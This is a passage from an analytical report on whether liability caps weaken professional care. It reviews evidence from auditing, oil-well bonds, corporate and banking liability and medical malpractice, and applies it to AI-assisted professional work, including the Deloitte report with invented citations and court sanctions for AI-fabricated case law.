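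Laitinen's master's thesis at the University of Vaasa in Finland, *The Effect of Limiting Auditors' Liability on Audit Quality* (2011), made a similar comparison using the 2008 accounts of 1,174 listed companies. The companies came from three countries with caps (Belgium, Germany and Greece) and three without (Finland, France and Sweden). Laitinen expected larger abnormal accruals under a cap, especially among clients of smaller audit firms, which have less reputation to protect, but found neither effect.

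This evidence is weak support for caps. With only three countries on each side, any other difference, such as how strictly regulators enforce accounting rules, could hide the effect of the cap. The one year studied was also during a financial crisis, when many companies had unusual accounts. London Economics had a similar problem because few countries had caps, and it warned that accruals reflect only one dimension of quality.

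Studying agreements that limit an auditor's liability to a client avoids the problem of comparing countries. Louis, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of the Extant Clauses Limiting Auditor Liability on Audit Fees*, found that clients with such agreements paid lower fees, and found no evidence of worse financial reporting in general. This suggests clients can give up some of their right to sue in exchange for lower fees, the kind of bargain that Giudici would allow and Australian law mostly prevents.

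But many American agreements limited liability only mildly. Cooley's *WSJ article re increase in reporting of caps on auditor liability*, a law firm's note on press coverage of the agreements, describes clauses that sent disputes to arbitration or similar procedures, waived punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish), or stopped a client from transferring its claim to a company that bought it. ICAEW adds that American auditors cannot limit liability for their own negligence. An auditor who misses a $100 million fraud under terms like these still faces a claim for $100 million. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a cap that would cut the claim to $75 million or less.

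American legislation also changed auditors' exposure only moderately. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* covers 554 investor lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2007 over accounts that companies later restated. Some legal restrictions on liability were associated with a modest fall in how often investors sued the auditor and how often the auditor paid, but the restrictions did not affect the size of settlements. Researchers have tried to measure whether a 1995 American law that protected auditors made audits worse, but Lennox and Li doubt that anyone can tell, because all the large firms became limited liability partnerships at about the same time.

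### When the client bears more of the loss

Another American legal change shifted responsibility for bad accounts from auditors towards clients. In the early twentieth century, a client's own carelessness could completely defeat its claim against an auditor. Some state courts softened this with the "audit interference rule", which let an auditor blame the client only if the client's carelessness had interfered with the audit. Wiggin and Dana's *Defending Audit Malpractice Cases*, which takes the auditors' side, argues that the rule no longer makes sense now that courts can divide fault among everyone responsible.

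*Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Mayberry, Park and Zhang, 2024) compares companies before and after states adopted or rejected the rule, which happened at different times. Rejecting the rule moved liability from auditors to clients. After a state did so, companies became less likely to restate their accounts and paid higher audit fees. Mayberry, Park and Zhang conclude that clients with more at stake bought more thorough audits. According to a summary by the Translational Research Center (2025) at Temple, Park's university, the data run from 2000 to 2015, and restatements did not change significantly when a state adopted the rule and so increased auditors' liability.

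This is the strongest support for caps in the evidence from auditing. Cuts in auditors' liability were associated with better accounts, and increases had no detectable effect. A cap leaves the client with more of the loss, so it should also give clients a reason to pay for better checking. The higher fees make it less likely that restatements fell only because auditors stopped finding errors.

The comparison is limited, however, because the interference rule divided the same total liability differently, while a cap reduces the total. The improvement was also greatest among large clients and those at high risk of lawsuits, which have lawyers and audit committees to notice a change in state law and respond to it. A small client, such as a café owner, probably won't ask for a second reviewer after seeing a line about limited liability in an accountant's emails.

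### Studies that found harm

The clearest recent evidence of harm comes from Chinese auditors' insurance. At the end of 2019, China changed its securities law to make it much easier for investors to sue. Courts held audit firms liable in about 25 cases from 2020 to 2023, compared with two in the previous twenty years. One firm in Guangdong was held liable for 2.459 billion yuan of investors' losses and went bankrupt.

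Cui, Gao and colleagues, in *The Impact of Auditors' Liability Insurance on Audit Quality*, studied 11,317 yearly observations of listed companies from 2019 to 2022. They measured each audit firm's insurance limit as a share of its annual income, which averaged 24%. Firms with more cover relative to income spent less time and money on their audits, and their clients had larger abnormal accruals. The link was stronger where auditors faced greater legal risk.

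The effect is small. Clients of an audit firm with a typical amount of extra cover (one standard deviation) were estimated to have abnormal accruals about 2% larger than average, and the result is only just statistically significant by the usual test. Firms also choose how much insurance to buy, so those that expected trouble may have bought more. Even so, the finding about time and money matters more than the accruals, because it shows firms doing less work, as moral hazard theory predicts.

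Earlier Chinese research reached conflicting conclusions, mostly from years when auditors seldom lost in court. The best-designed study, by Qi and Yuan and cited by Cui and colleagues, found that clients' financial reporting improved after a 2012 rule change. Regulators had raised the insurance and reserves a firm needed to audit listed companies, from 6 million to 80 million yuan. Because the change was compulsory, firms' own choices about cover explain less of the result. The result also fits Shavell's argument that compulsory insurance gives a firm with few assets more to lose, though only if the insurer rewards care.

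Both Chinese findings could be right, because extra insurance cover may make firms with little at stake more careful but reduce care at firms that already fear being sued. An Australian scheme that combines compulsory insurance with a liability cap might have the same mixed effect.

Two American papers from 2025 reach conflicting results. According to *Does Auditor Litigation Risk Constrain Corporate Tax Avoidance?*, companies avoided more tax in New Jersey and California, where auditors faced less risk of lawsuits. The effect was stronger for companies audited by the largest firms, which suggests that those firms' reputations did not make up for weaker liability. Tax avoidance is often legal, though, so it is only indirect evidence of careless auditing.

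According to *Collateral Damage* (2025), a conference paper, making auditors liable to more people hurt shareholders. Managers turned to "real earnings management", reaching profit targets through business decisions such as cutting useful spending, and their companies lost value. A researcher who looked only at accruals could have missed this.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI

Together, these studies are evidence against the view that any cut in liability quickly leads to careless work. They are much weaker evidence about the rare, very expensive errors that matter most under a cap.

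Suppose that limited liability raised the share of audits that miss a disaster from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that each missed disaster left the client's accruals wrong by 10% of its assets. The average error across all audits would rise by only 0.04% of assets. Lennox and Li had accruals data for 60,968 audits, but their estimate still has a margin of error of several tenths of one percent of assets. They would almost certainly have found no effect, even though investors were losing far more money. Restatements are better for studying rare errors because each one counts separately, but the main study that uses them did not test a cap.

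Claims in Australia also seldom come near the cap, so the average quality of a profession's work would probably look the same with or without one, even if the few largest jobs were checked much less than they should be.

Auditors of listed companies have other reasons to be careful. London Economics considered reputation and the actions of supervisors as important as liability, and Lennox and Li also thought reputation might explain their result. Investors, journalists and regulators read the accounts of a listed company, and an auditor can lose clients around the world after a scandal. Most professionals covered by Australian caps have no such audience. When a suburban accountant uses AI to write advice on selling a family business, the client may be the only reader.

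The main British and European data end in 2008, the American restatement data in 2015 and the Chinese insurance data in 2022, so people did nearly all the audit work these studies cover. When human auditors take less care, they usually skip a step that auditing standards require, which leaves a gap in the file. An AI system can fill in every step of the file even if no one checks the result. AI also reduces the work of drafting much more than the work of checking, so checking becomes the largest task left to cut. If liability matters more when carelessness is easy and hard to detect, these studies will understate the effect of a cap on AI-assisted work.

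### What Britain's audit regulator expects of AI

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, issued guidance in March 2026 on generative AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps with some autonomy. The FRC calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator and says it is not a response to known quality problems (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance therefore gives no evidence that AI has made British audits worse, though such evidence would take time to appear. The law firm DAC Beachcroft (2026) notes that the FRC sees AI moving from experiments to live audits, and that the guidance adds no new auditing standards.

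The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes three ways that AI can damage an audit. The system's output may be faulty, an auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when everyone follows it. A language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. When several components work in sequence, a small error in one can grow as later ones build on it.

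In one of the FRC's examples, a firm uses an AI tool to assess each of a company's internal controls separately and then combine the results. The firm doesn't instruct the tool to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall rating is too high. Full verification, as in the earlier AI example, would find nothing wrong, because the shared weaknesses are missing from the tool's output. The firm would need someone who knows the client well enough to notice what is missing, and that person costs more.

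The FRC recommends four kinds of safeguard: good system design, certification of tools before use, staff training and governance, and human review of what the tools produce. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) leaves how much of each a firm needs to professional judgement. The FRC insists that people remain accountable for the audit, but a firm still decides how many hours of review to pay for.

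A cap should affect tool certification and human review differently. A firm certifies a tool once and may then use it in hundreds of audits. Suppose a faulty tool could put the same error into fifty audits, each with a $2 million cap and a loss at least that large. The firm could owe $100 million, because the Australian cap applies to each claim separately. A test that reduces the chance of such a fault by one percentage point would be worth up to $1 million to the firm. Human review protects one audit at a time, so the same reduction in risk is worth only $20,000. A capped firm therefore has a much stronger reason to test its tools than to review their output for each client, and review may be where auditors need the most outside pressure.

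Records would make that pressure easier to apply, since quality reviewers depend on them. The FRC also issued guidance in June 2025 on how firms should document an AI tool (McArdle and Benz, 2026, *AI accountability in professional services*).

Other British professional bodies are also still working out their rules. According to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* (2026), a group of accountancy bodies issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI for comment in June 2026. Surveyors already have a standard from their professional body, RICS, which has been mandatory since March 2026 and which McArdle and Benz describe as more prescriptive than the rest. RICS calls it a global standard, so it should also apply to members who value property in Australia, whatever their liability cap.

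## What limited liability did to care in medicine, industry and banking

Researchers who study auditors have to infer care from the accounts that companies publish. In medicine, industry and banking, they can often count the harm itself, such as injured patients, abandoned oil wells and lost deposits. They can also study changes in liability that courts or legislatures imposed, which firms did not choose for themselves. The study closest to the Australian schemes comes from Texas, because it tests compulsory insurance, which is half of the Australian bargain. (Sums in this section are in US dollars except where they describe Australian caps.)

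### Texas oil producers who had to carry insurance

When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to seal it with cement so that oil and salt water don't leak into the groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars a well, and small Texas producers could avoid the expense by going out of business and leaving the well to the state. Fines did little to stop them. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on companies for breaking oil and gas rules, most often because they were bankrupt.

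In 2001 the legislature required every producer to post a bond. Until then, a producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. After the change, nearly all producers bought surety bonds, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer fails and leaves damage behind.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effect of the bond rule by comparing firms that had to comply at different times. Each firm had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, and that date depended on when the firm had first registered. Firms that needed a bond in April were therefore much like firms that didn't need one until October, so comparing them separates the effect of the bond from that of oil prices and other events of the year.

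A $25,000 bond covered up to ten wells. According to an earlier version of the study, Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, or $250 to $625. A firm with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 10% to 15% or more, at least $2,500, and might also have to put up collateral. The table combines results from that version and Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

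| Outcome | Change after the bond rule | How Boomhower measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | About 6% more left within a year (10% to 12% of the smallest firms, almost none of the largest) | Firms just before and just after the rule began |
| Output of the smaller firms that stayed | Down about 5% | Firms with and without bonds in the same month |
| Wells left unplugged by departing firms | From about 16 a month to 3 | Before and after |
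| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 23% | Before and after |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | Down about 69% | Before and after |

The firms that left had broken the water rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed, and 22% of them faced plugging costs of more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5% of the firms that stayed. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 16% among producers that stayed in business and by 19% overall, so most of the improvement came from existing firms changing how they worked. Large drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). That fits the theory, since an insurer's promise gives no new reason to be careful to a firm that can already pay for the damage it does.

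The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on pollution, where Boomhower could only compare the years before and after the rule. Boomhower found that Louisiana had no sudden fall in blowouts and that the other Texas rule changes of the time were mostly procedural. Even so, the 69% fall in blowouts looks too large for the bonds alone to have caused. The small producers, which together pumped a fifth of the state's oil and gas, had about 40% of the blowouts. Even if all of those had stopped, the rate would have fallen by only 40%, so the drop must include large firms, which the other results suggest the rule barely affected. The drop also began when the law passed, months before any firm needed a bond. Boomhower suggests that firms were trying to earn cheaper premiums in advance, which is possible. The changes in abandoned wells and rule violations are easier to attribute to the rule,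 because they were greatest among small firms.

The bonds were also small, at most a few thousand dollars a well, while a bad blowout can cost tens of millions. Other states have required even less. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with what 13 state agencies spent on plugging wells and found that the bonds fell short of the average cost in 11 states. The Texas amounts were also out of date. McFarland notes in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that the legislature had last revised them in 1991. Australian caps are less likely to become outdated, because each scheme expires within six years.

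Small producers objected to the rule much as Australian professionals had objected to the price of insurance. Supporters of a bill to change the law argued in 2003 that many small producers could not buy bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization, which analyses bills for legislators. Boomhower thinks market failures played little part. Many insurers and banks offered bonds, and most buyers paid only a few percent. Other operators acquired 88% of departing firms' leases, so most of the oil production continued under new owners.

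Earlier research suggests the same but is less reliable because it compares different states or industries. A study by Alberini and Austin, which Boomhower cites, found fewer toxic accidents in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. That exception would make sense if those firms could not pay damages anyway.

### Parent companies that no longer had to clean up

The Texas rule raised the amount that small firms stood to lose, while a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, lowered it for some large corporate groups. Regional appeals courts had disagreed about when the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites required a parent company to pay for pollution caused by a company it owned. Some had held parents liable fairly readily. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, and so gave parents in those regions a protection that parents elsewhere already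 had.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies gained liability protection, compared with plants whose parent companies did not. The companies spent less on controlling pollution, but did not produce more or move production between plants. Oren Sussman, an Oxford finance academic who reviewed the paper for a conference, puts the fall in pollution-control activity linked to production at 15% to 17% and calls the research careful (Sussman, 2019, *Discussion*).

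Akey and Appel's results show that the increase came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries. A parent's liability only matters when the subsidiary can't pay, so this pattern makes the liability explanation more convincing than the average figure does alone. The study is limited to one ruling about one statute, and the victims were mostly neighbours, who could not ask a plant about its safety measures or pay extra for better ones.

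A company can also obtain this kind of protection by selling a risky asset to someone who can't pay for the consequences. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), a study of hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four American states between 1992 and 2023, found that owners often sold low-revenue wells to smaller firms. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had changed hands and stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and those sold to small firms were the least likely. The study does not prove that sellers were escaping liability, because small firms can also run old wells more cheaply. A large accounting firm could similarly send AI-drafted work to a contractor with few assets, but it would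 usually still be answerable to the client for the advice it signed.

### Bankers who could protect the family's money

In nineteenth-century New England, new marital property laws stopped a banker's creditors from taking his wife's property. The laws applied only to new marriages, so bankers who had married earlier still had their whole household's wealth at risk. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared banks from 1867 to 1880 by when their managers had married.

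Banks run by men who married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital than banks run by men who had married before it. They also made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. This makes it harder to attribute the results to some other difference between the two groups, such as the later-married bankers probably being younger.

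Limited liability might still be worthwhile if it led bankers to finance useful but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues tested this by checking which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census used steam power, which required a large upfront investment. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after a law limiting their liability.

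The case differs from a modern liability cap in that the bankers had no insurer to cover their losses and were choosing which risks to take rather than checking for mistakes. There was also no deposit insurance, as Koudijs and colleagues point out, so depositors had their own savings at stake and every reason to watch their bank, but they did not prevent the additional risk.

The British auditors who became limited liability partnerships also took on riskier clients, though their audits did not get measurably worse. The bankers took on riskier clients and their work did get worse. One possible reason for the difference is that an auditor who signed a careless opinion could still lose everything, while the marriage laws protected a banker who made a bad loan.

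### Damages caps for American doctors

American states have experimented with damages caps for doctors for decades. Most limit only compensation for pain and suffering (noneconomic damages), so an injured patient can still recover lost earnings and medical bills in full.

Zabinski and Black's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022) linked malpractice caps to higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, the paper compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in other states. Safety generally got worse after the caps, as measured by federal patient safety indicators, which count events such as avoidable complications. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Medical Malpractice "Caps" Can Harm Patient Safety and Increase Health Care Costs* cites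 a 2022 report from the University of California, Los Angeles, that puts the increase in adverse events at 16%. The Center campaigns against caps, so its choice of figure deserves some caution.

Relias Media, a healthcare trade publisher, reports that Black's research found no increase in deaths under the caps. In separate work, Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black also found no evidence that caps affect mortality. Careless treatment that injures patients without killing them could easily increase without showing up in death rates.

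*Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (NBER, 2014), by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, found that caps did not seem to change the quality of care. The paper compared caps with a different reform, in which states stopped judging doctors by the custom of their local area and began judging them by a national standard. That reform was associated with higher quality scores.

Research on childbirth is just as divided. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, found in American birth records from 1989 to 2001 that caps on noneconomic damages increased both caesarean sections and complications, but the rise in complications appeared only in some versions of their analysis, according to Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008). Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between bad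 outcomes and either the price of malpractice insurance or reforms such as caps. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may push obstetricians to take more precautions than patients need, in which case limiting liability would do little harm.

Currie and MacLeod also studied a reform of joint and several liability, the "deep pockets" rule that exposed auditors to other people's share of a loss. The reform reduced both caesareans and complications. A likely reason is that doctors could no longer count on a richer hospital to pay for their mistakes. Australia made a similar change with proportionate liability, so it may have strengthened care while the caps weakened it.

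Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much the caps cut payouts. Sharkey (2005) examined jury verdicts from 1992, 1996 and 2001 in counties across 22 states and found that caps did not significantly reduce total compensation. Sharkey argues that lawyers and juries shifted money from pain and suffering to uncapped categories. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman noted that caps usually apply only to later injuries or lawsuits, so their effect builds up slowly. After allowing for this, they found that caps clearly reduced both the number of paid claims and the size of the payments, according to the abstract published by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. Researchers looking for an immediate effect could easily have missed it.

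On balance, the medical evidence suggests that caps may cause a moderate number of extra injuries, but it doesn't settle the question. The best support comes from the five states that Zabinski and Black studied. Researchers also haven't settled whether liability makes drivers careful, despite nearly a dozen attempts by Jotwell's count.

### How far the results apply to Australian professionals

| Setting | What the defendant no longer had to pay | Was insurance already paying? | Was the harm easy to trace? | Who else was watching? |
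|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas producers | Anything above the firm's assets, until the bond rule restored part of it | Rarely, before the rule | Usually, since wells had a registered operator | State regulator |
| Parent companies | Anything above the subsidiary's assets | Varied | Often slow to appear | Environmental regulators |
| New England bankers | The wife's property | No | Yes, once loans failed | Depositors |
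| American doctors | Part of the award for pain and suffering | Nearly always | Often difficult | Hospitals and licensing boards |
| Australian professionals | Anything above the cap | Yes, up to the cap | Often difficult | Associations and some regulators |

The Texas results are good evidence in favour of the compulsory insurance in the Australian schemes, at least for small practices. A sole practitioner with few assets is in much the same position as a small oil producer, and requiring such firms to buy insurance can make them more careful and push some of the worst out of the market.

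But a surety bond encourages more care than an indemnity policy. When the state claimed on a bond, the insurer could demand the money back from the producer, whereas a professional's insurer absorbs the loss apart from the excess. Texas insurers could also set prices using each firm's compliance history, which the state regulator made available. An indemnity insurer may know about past claims, but a careless check of an AI draft leaves no public record. Associations could help by passing the results of quality reviews to insurers. Members might resist, though firms with good records could benefit.

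Texas also did this without capping anyone's liability. The insurer's risk stopped at the value of the bond, so insurers didn't need a law limiting what the producer owed. Professional indemnity insurers likewise limit their risk through the size of the policy. This weakens the argument that compulsory insurance requires a liability cap, but doesn't defeat it, because claims against professionals can be far larger than a $25,000 bond and fear of them might still drive some practitioners out. Losing the only accountant in a country town would hurt clients more than losing one producer would hurt an oil market.

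The *Bestfoods* study is a better guide for large professional firms. The parent companies could afford to pay, but the law stopped requiring them to, just as a cap stops requiring a large accounting firm to pay damages above a set amount. The study suggests that such a firm would reduce its spending on prevention somewhat, mainly on the few jobs where a mistake could cost more than the cap.

Outside supervision did not eliminate the effect in these settings. Environmental regulators still regulated the plants after *Bestfoods*, but emissions rose. Most small professional practices get less scrutiny than a chemical plant. Supervision may reduce the harm from a cap, but these results are a reason to doubt that it would prevent all of it, especially if the penalties are small.

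The medical findings are harder to apply. Australian schemes exclude personal injury, and their caps cover every kind of loss rather than just pain and suffering. Like Australian professionals, the doctors already had insurers paying for their mistakes. If caps still made them less careful, it may be because fewer patients sued, which spared doctors the lost time and damage to their reputation that insurance doesn't cover. A cap on pain and suffering can make an ordinary claim not worth a lawyer's effort. Australian caps start at $750,000 and leave smaller claims intact, so they should discourage far fewer clients.

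Frakes and Jena's result on standards is more useful. A higher cap would change little if a light check of AI drafts were common enough to pass as reasonable care. A clear national rule requiring someone to trace each figure to its source would make carelessness easier to prove, whatever the cap. The surveyors' mandatory AI standard might have this effect for valuers, but nobody has measured it yet.

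The finding that bankers were slow to admit losses probably applies less to Australian professionals, because an accountant who hides a known AI error from a client risks losing both the cap and the insurance. The finding that bankers took more risks is more likely to apply, since taking on a risky job is not dishonest. A reviewer who looked only at how well a firm checked its AI drafts would miss jobs that the firm should never have given to an AI system.

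## How large AI errors in professional work are, and who bears the loss

A liability cap can only make a firm less careful about losses bigger than the cap. The $10 million mistake in the earlier AI example was hypothetical. The AI errors that have become public have mostly cost the professionals responsible a few thousand dollars, and the largest known penalty is roughly $170,000. (Sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise.)

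### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for $440,000 to check whether the computer system behind automated welfare penalties was working as intended. The 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found a citation to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title didn't fit her field. Newsday (2025) reported that Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

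The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations received a journalist's questions on 22 August and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. The department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) contains the emails and letters that followed. According to the journalist, Burton Crawford had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist, and Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. An article by another academic also seemed to be invented. Deloitte had given the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a point about system design, but the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judge. Rudge thought this was the most serious error because the department was relying on the report to find out whether it was complying with the law.

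On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, complained to Deloitte that the firm had never told the department that AI was the cause. Rishniw noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of $97,587.11.

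Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer. It had fixed the footnotes and rewritten its summary of the *Amato* case, a lawsuit over the government's unlawful "robodebt" scheme for recovering welfare payments. It said its findings and recommendations had not changed. In October the department announced that Deloitte had agreed to repay the instalment. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, said the firm should refund the whole fee.

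Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department on 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), carries the standard notice that a scheme approved under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. Deloitte has to include this notice on ordinary correspondence, so it doesn't indicate whether the firm expected to need the cap.

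### Whether the cap mattered to Deloitte

Deloitte delivered the report nine days before the current chartered accountants' scheme began, so the original errors would have fallen under the previous scheme, if a minister had extended it beyond its five-year term from October 2019. The ACT Government's published copy of the previous scheme caps liability at $10 million for fees from $300,000 to just under $500,000, excluding goods and services tax. Deloitte's $440,000 fee falls in that band even if it included tax, since it would then be $400,000 before tax. The current scheme has the same cap for this band.

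Deloitte repaid about 22% of the fee, and this refund was less than 1% of the cap. The cap would have mattered only if the department had proved a loss of more than $10 million, or about 23 times the fee. A loss that large is conceivable, because the department might have had to compensate thousands of people if it had relied on a false statement of the law and kept imposing unlawful penalties. But the department said that the substance of the report stood, so its loss was probably mostly staff time and embarrassment.

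The cap also doesn't explain the carelessness well, because checking the references would have cost little. If the check had cost $5,000, the refund alone would have made it worthwhile as long as the firm expected at least a 5% chance of someone noticing the errors. Deloitte's staff may have thought the chance was lower, or may not have considered it. The client published the report without spotting the errors, which came to light because one reader happened to know the field.

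A similar case in Canada took longer to emerge. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly CA$1.6 million for a 526-page report on health care. The province released it in May 2025, and a local news outlet found false citations in it in November, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Some of the invented papers named real researchers who had never worked together. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations. No refund had become public by late November.

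The Canadian errors could have cost more because some of the invented papers were cited to support conclusions about which health measures were cost-effective. A province that funded the wrong measures could lose far more than the fee, but it would struggle to prove how much because it might have chosen the same measures anyway.

### Court sanctions for invented citations

The best records of AI errors concern invented citations in court documents, because a judge and an opponent both have reason to look them up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions around the world that deal with material invented by AI. The list had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in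 legal filings*, 2026). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and thinks the problem is small, all things considered. But part of the fall may be due to the time decisions take to reach the list. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions after the end of 2025. If the third-quarter figure eventually grows by about a quarter, as the older total did, the decline disappears.

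Most lawyers who are caught pay little. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries on 12 October 2026 and found 587 that involved lawyers. Of these, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of US$3,000 and a maximum of US$110,204. These sums include awards of the opponent's legal fees as well as penalties. Courts also imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, and several judges said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came to light. Such leniency gives lawyers a good reason to admit a mistake, but less reason to prevent one. In one Los Angeles case, the judge set the sanction at US$999.99, a cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

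Australian penalties are similar. In December 2025, *Solicitor, 2 counsel referred to regulator for AI use* (Neilson, 2025) reported that the Federal Circuit and Family Court had ordered a South Australian solicitor to pay $10,000 for costs wasted through AI errors, and had referred the solicitor and two barristers to their regulators. In September 2026, a migration lawyer was reprimanded and had to pay about $9,000 personally (Carolino, 2026, *FCFCOA sanctions lawyer for improper genAI use in migration case*; Neilson, 2026, *$9k penalty for lawyer’s ‘unacceptable’ use of AI*). An earlier study of more than 520 cases in ten jurisdictions put Australia close behind the United States (LawFuel, *Courts Drowning in Fake AI Cases as New Report Sounds Alarm*). In August 2026, *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) called the misuse of AI a fixture of Australian courtrooms.

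Some penalties elsewhere have been harsher. An Ontario tribunal suspended a sole practitioner for six months and ordered her to pay CA$10,000 in costs for citing non-existent cases and then misleading the court about them (Law Society of Ireland, *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’*, 2026). The highest Canadian costs order by June 2026 was CA$31,150, according to Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). In November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of errors (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

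American lawyers have no equivalent of the Australian cap, but they make up most of the lawyers on Charlotin's list. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the country's most prestigious firms, filed a document in 2026 with more than 40 AI errors. Lawyers can clearly be this careless without a cap. We can't tell from the list whether caps make such carelessness more common, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers in each country prepare with AI.

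### What clients have lost

A court sanction punishes the lawyer, and its size has little to do with what the client stood to lose. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a barrister in a US$21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented. The judge identified the problem, but if an error like that had cost a client the case, a cap of A$1.5 million would have limited the liability of a New South Wales solicitor at a small firm to about a twentieth of the loss.

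No opponent checks a professional's advice. If an accountant's memo on restructuring a family business contains a mistake, the client may learn of it only when the tax office audits the business years later. The public record therefore over-represents errors that someone caught early and at little cost. Similarly, *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis*, in National Magazine, notes that its 249 Canadian court cases include only the fabrications that judges noticed and wrote about.

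No published judgment appears to have awarded a client damages for a professional's AI-assisted advice. Insurance Insider US reports negligence cases against American law firms that relied on AI output, but without published awards it is hard to judge the size of the losses. Some large losses may have been settled confidentially. The legal basis for such claims is fairly settled, at least in England. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports that an expert taskforce chaired by one of the country's most senior judges concluded that existing law covers professionals who use AI negligently, and sometimes those who negligently fail to use it.

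All known payments so far are below $500,000, the lowest cap that the New South Wales Act allows. This is some evidence that caps have not yet had much effect on payments for AI errors, but it is weak evidence about the future, because claims take years to arrive.

### How often AI tools make mistakes

The best-known error rates come from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. It found that specialist legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These tools search a database of real documents before answering, which was supposed to prevent fabricated answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in April 2026 an American appeals court, in a case about a lawyer who had used a leading legal research company's AI tool, warned that the risk of errors remains even with products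 from trusted suppliers.

Newer evidence tells us more about the kinds of mistakes that remain than about how often they happen. Hicks describes tests that Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, ran on AI-written legal briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. The cases they cited were real, and the briefs looked like ordinary legal writing.

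Small error rates add up over a job. If a piece of advice depends on ten answers from an AI system, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 10%. At the old 17% rate, it would be 84%. Most of these errors would be harmless or easy to spot, so the earlier example's 0.5% chance of a disastrous error surviving a light check is not obviously too high or too low.

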